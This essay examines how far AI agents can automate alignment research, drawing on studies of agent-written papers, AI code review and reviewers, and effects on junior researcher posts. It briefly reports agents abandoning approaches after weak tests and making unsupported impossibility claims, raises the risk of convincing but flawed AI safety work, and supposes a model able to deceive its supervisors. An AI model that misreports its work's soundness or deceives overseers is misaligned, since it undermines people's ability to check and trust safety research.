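In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions whose answers no program could score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. Those papers' authors then graded the agents' answers as they would conference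 submissions.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model time and access to chips for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computer setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Humans helped only in limited ways, such as fixing a software bug, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing. Most of the team's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

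The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways to detect unfamiliar data. When they failed on artificial examples, it argued that no such method could exist.

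Most of the AI reviews the agents received were negative and identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have gone back and tried another approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In human teams, the lead usually decides when to abandon two months of work.

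A second attempt at the data question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems. It did find a real-world dataset, but it used up its budget in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders disclosed that they were already known for doubting that AI systems would soon begin runaway self-improvement. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't simply report failure. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, which might do better.

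Both studies mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model. In the study by Chen and colleagues, every attempt got a score that showed whether it was an improvement. Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to work out what counted as progress.

### What experiments and proofs can settle

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can check with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, from conceptual research, which they can't check that way and mostly have to judge by thinking about it. He considers this a weak check, and notes that people still disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

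People have less to do in empirical research, but how much less depends on the task. When the goal is to improve a score, agents can take over the engineering and much of an Iterator's work. Someone still has to build the test and decide whether a better score means a safer model. Carlsmith thinks ordinary science is harder to check than this kind of task, but that people have a good record of doing it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the graders could easily tell that the experiments were poor. People still had to choose the experiments and drop bad approaches, a large part of a research lead's job.

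People also have to check agents' conceptual research. An agent might argue, for example, that a training method would still work on a model clever enough to deceive its supervisors. There may be no such model to test, and a proof would rest on assumptions about how the model behaves. Ten more such arguments would give a lead more to read without making any of them easier to judge. Carlsmith hopes that agents doing empirical research could help indirectly by developing and testing better ways to supervise AI systems.

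David Africa, who works at AISI and later graded the personas paper for Kirgis and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026). He expected agents to do nearly all clearly specified engineering in alignment research within 6 to 12 months. He advised funders to stop paying for people to carry out experiments and instead spend heavily on researchers with good taste.

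Africa thought the main shortage was of people who could turn a vague worry into a precise question. For example, someone has to define deception precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. He guessed that AI might roughly double people's progress on such work, but expected no bigger change within 18 months.

His prediction about engineering fits what the agents did that summer, though he co-authored the study, so he isn't an independent witness. His advice on funding is less certain. His own note cites another researcher's view that the field is short of smart people to carry out research. Rescuing an open-ended project when the first approach fails takes more than writing code to a specification. Agents still do the rescuing badly, and a funder who stopped paying people for both kinds of work would lose it.

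### Whether checking becomes the limit

Even when agents do good work, someone has to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer gave engineers 12 months, starting in June 2025, to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

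The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The company coped partly by having people check less:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures mean that people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, while the number that got no human comment roughly quadrupled.

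Code quality didn't obviously suffer. Engineers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company could therefore partly avoid the bottleneck of checking changes, but nobody yet knows how this affected quality.

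An alignment team may find it harder than a software team to check less of its work. Broken software often crashes or annoys a customer, but a flawed experiment can produce a convincing chart that nobody questions until someone repeats the work. Suppose a lead has 20 hours a week for supervision and needs two hours to check an experiment properly, which allows 10 checks a week. If AI agents finish 30 experiments, the lead must leave 20 unchecked or spend only 40 minutes on each.

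AI reviewers can help, but they don't yet replace people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and people hadn't, 82% were correct. But only about half of the specific criticisms from a panel of three AI reviewers matched those from a human panel. AI reviewers also repeated one another far more than people did, so adding a second AI reviewer brings fewer new criticisms than adding a second person.

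A trial at AAAI, another large AI conference, had similarly mixed results. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 54% of the people surveyed found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell how good their AI reviewers were either. The reviewers mostly rejected the agents' two papers, but both were poor, so the rejections don't show that the reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

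A researcher can check a flaw that an AI reviewer reports, but if the reviewer reports none, the researcher doesn't know whether the work is sound or the reviewer missed something. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this uncertainty could be dangerous even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Agents might produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice, and a company could then wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. This is an argument about what could happen rather than a finding, and it applies most to research that people find hard to supervise.

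Agents also make it harder to decide what deserves a close look. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to treat clear writing as a sign of clear thinking, which worked while good writing took effort. Now that anyone can produce polished text with little effort, Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues instead wrote papers so dense that the graders struggled to see what mattered. In both cases, a lead has to examine the experiment itself, which takes longer than reading a good summary.

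### Experienced and junior engineers

Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS in late 2025 that the way they worked had completely changed in three years. They were moving towards agents that built entire features on their own. Employers said senior engineers used these tools far more effectively because they told the agent how to improve bad code. Juniors often let it through, they said, and someone later had to rewrite it.

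He and colleagues found a smaller difference between ordinary and senior engineers. After starting to use AI, ordinary engineers completed about 27% more changes and senior engineers about 42% more, but the gap could be chance. Both findings could be true, because a junior who accepts bad code also completes more changes. A better comparison would follow the code for a year or two and measure how much of each group's work others had to redo.

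Managers gained the most, completing about 86% more changes, probably because many had written little code before. Research leads who stopped running experiments to supervise people might also be able to run some again with agents. This would help keep their judgement sharp but leave them less time for their teams.

Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste who could direct AI systems. In the comments on the MATS report, Teichman said the large AI companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years. That helps explain why employers expected Connectors to become more valuable. If agents can test an idea in a week instead of three months, people with many good ideas can find out which ones work while relying less on people who mainly run experiments.

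Chen and colleagues' results support the first half of this forecast, since their agents did much of an Iterator's work. The second half depends on agents remaining worse than people at setting agendas. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were much worse at this in mid-2026, but this gap may not last the full two to five years.

### Fewer junior posts and future leads

Junior posts also train future research leads. Someone who spends two years running other people's experiments sees which ideas fail and how an experienced researcher reacts. If AI agents run the experiments, employers may no longer have a reason to create junior posts.

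In the hypothetical field where each lead trains five people every three years and one in five becomes a lead, the number of leads grows by about 26% a year. If agents replace three of the five trainees, growth falls to about 12%. The lead could use the freed time to teach the remaining two, and if that doubled their chances of becoming leads, growth would recover to about 22%. But the lead can't give them that extra attention if the freed time goes to checking the agents' work.

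Individual employers have little reason to preserve entry-level jobs when AI systems can do the engineering. A team that trains a junior researcher pays for the supervision, but the researcher may work elsewhere by the time they can lead projects. Fewer entry-level jobs would leave more young researchers without work and eventually worsen the shortage of mentors. Funders could pay for training posts, but they would have to cover mentors' time as well as trainees' salaries.

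Agents could also help people learn to lead sooner. A newcomer used to spend months building software for one experiment. With agents, the same person might choose, run and interpret 10 experiments in that time, and so get much more practice at the most important part of the job. This works only if they find out why their choices were good or bad. A junior who accepts whatever the agent produces could learn very little from the 10 experiments, so a mentor still needs to ask why they chose each one.

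It is too early to know how many junior posts in alignment research will disappear. MATS collected employers' expectations and didn't count jobs, and the outcome also depends heavily on how fast agents' judgement improves. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when someone who started a fellowship in autumn 2026 would have about 18 months' experience. If agents can choose good experiments by then, the field will need fewer human leads to run its empirical work. Otherwise, employers who stopped hiring juniors in 2026 will struggle to find trained leads.
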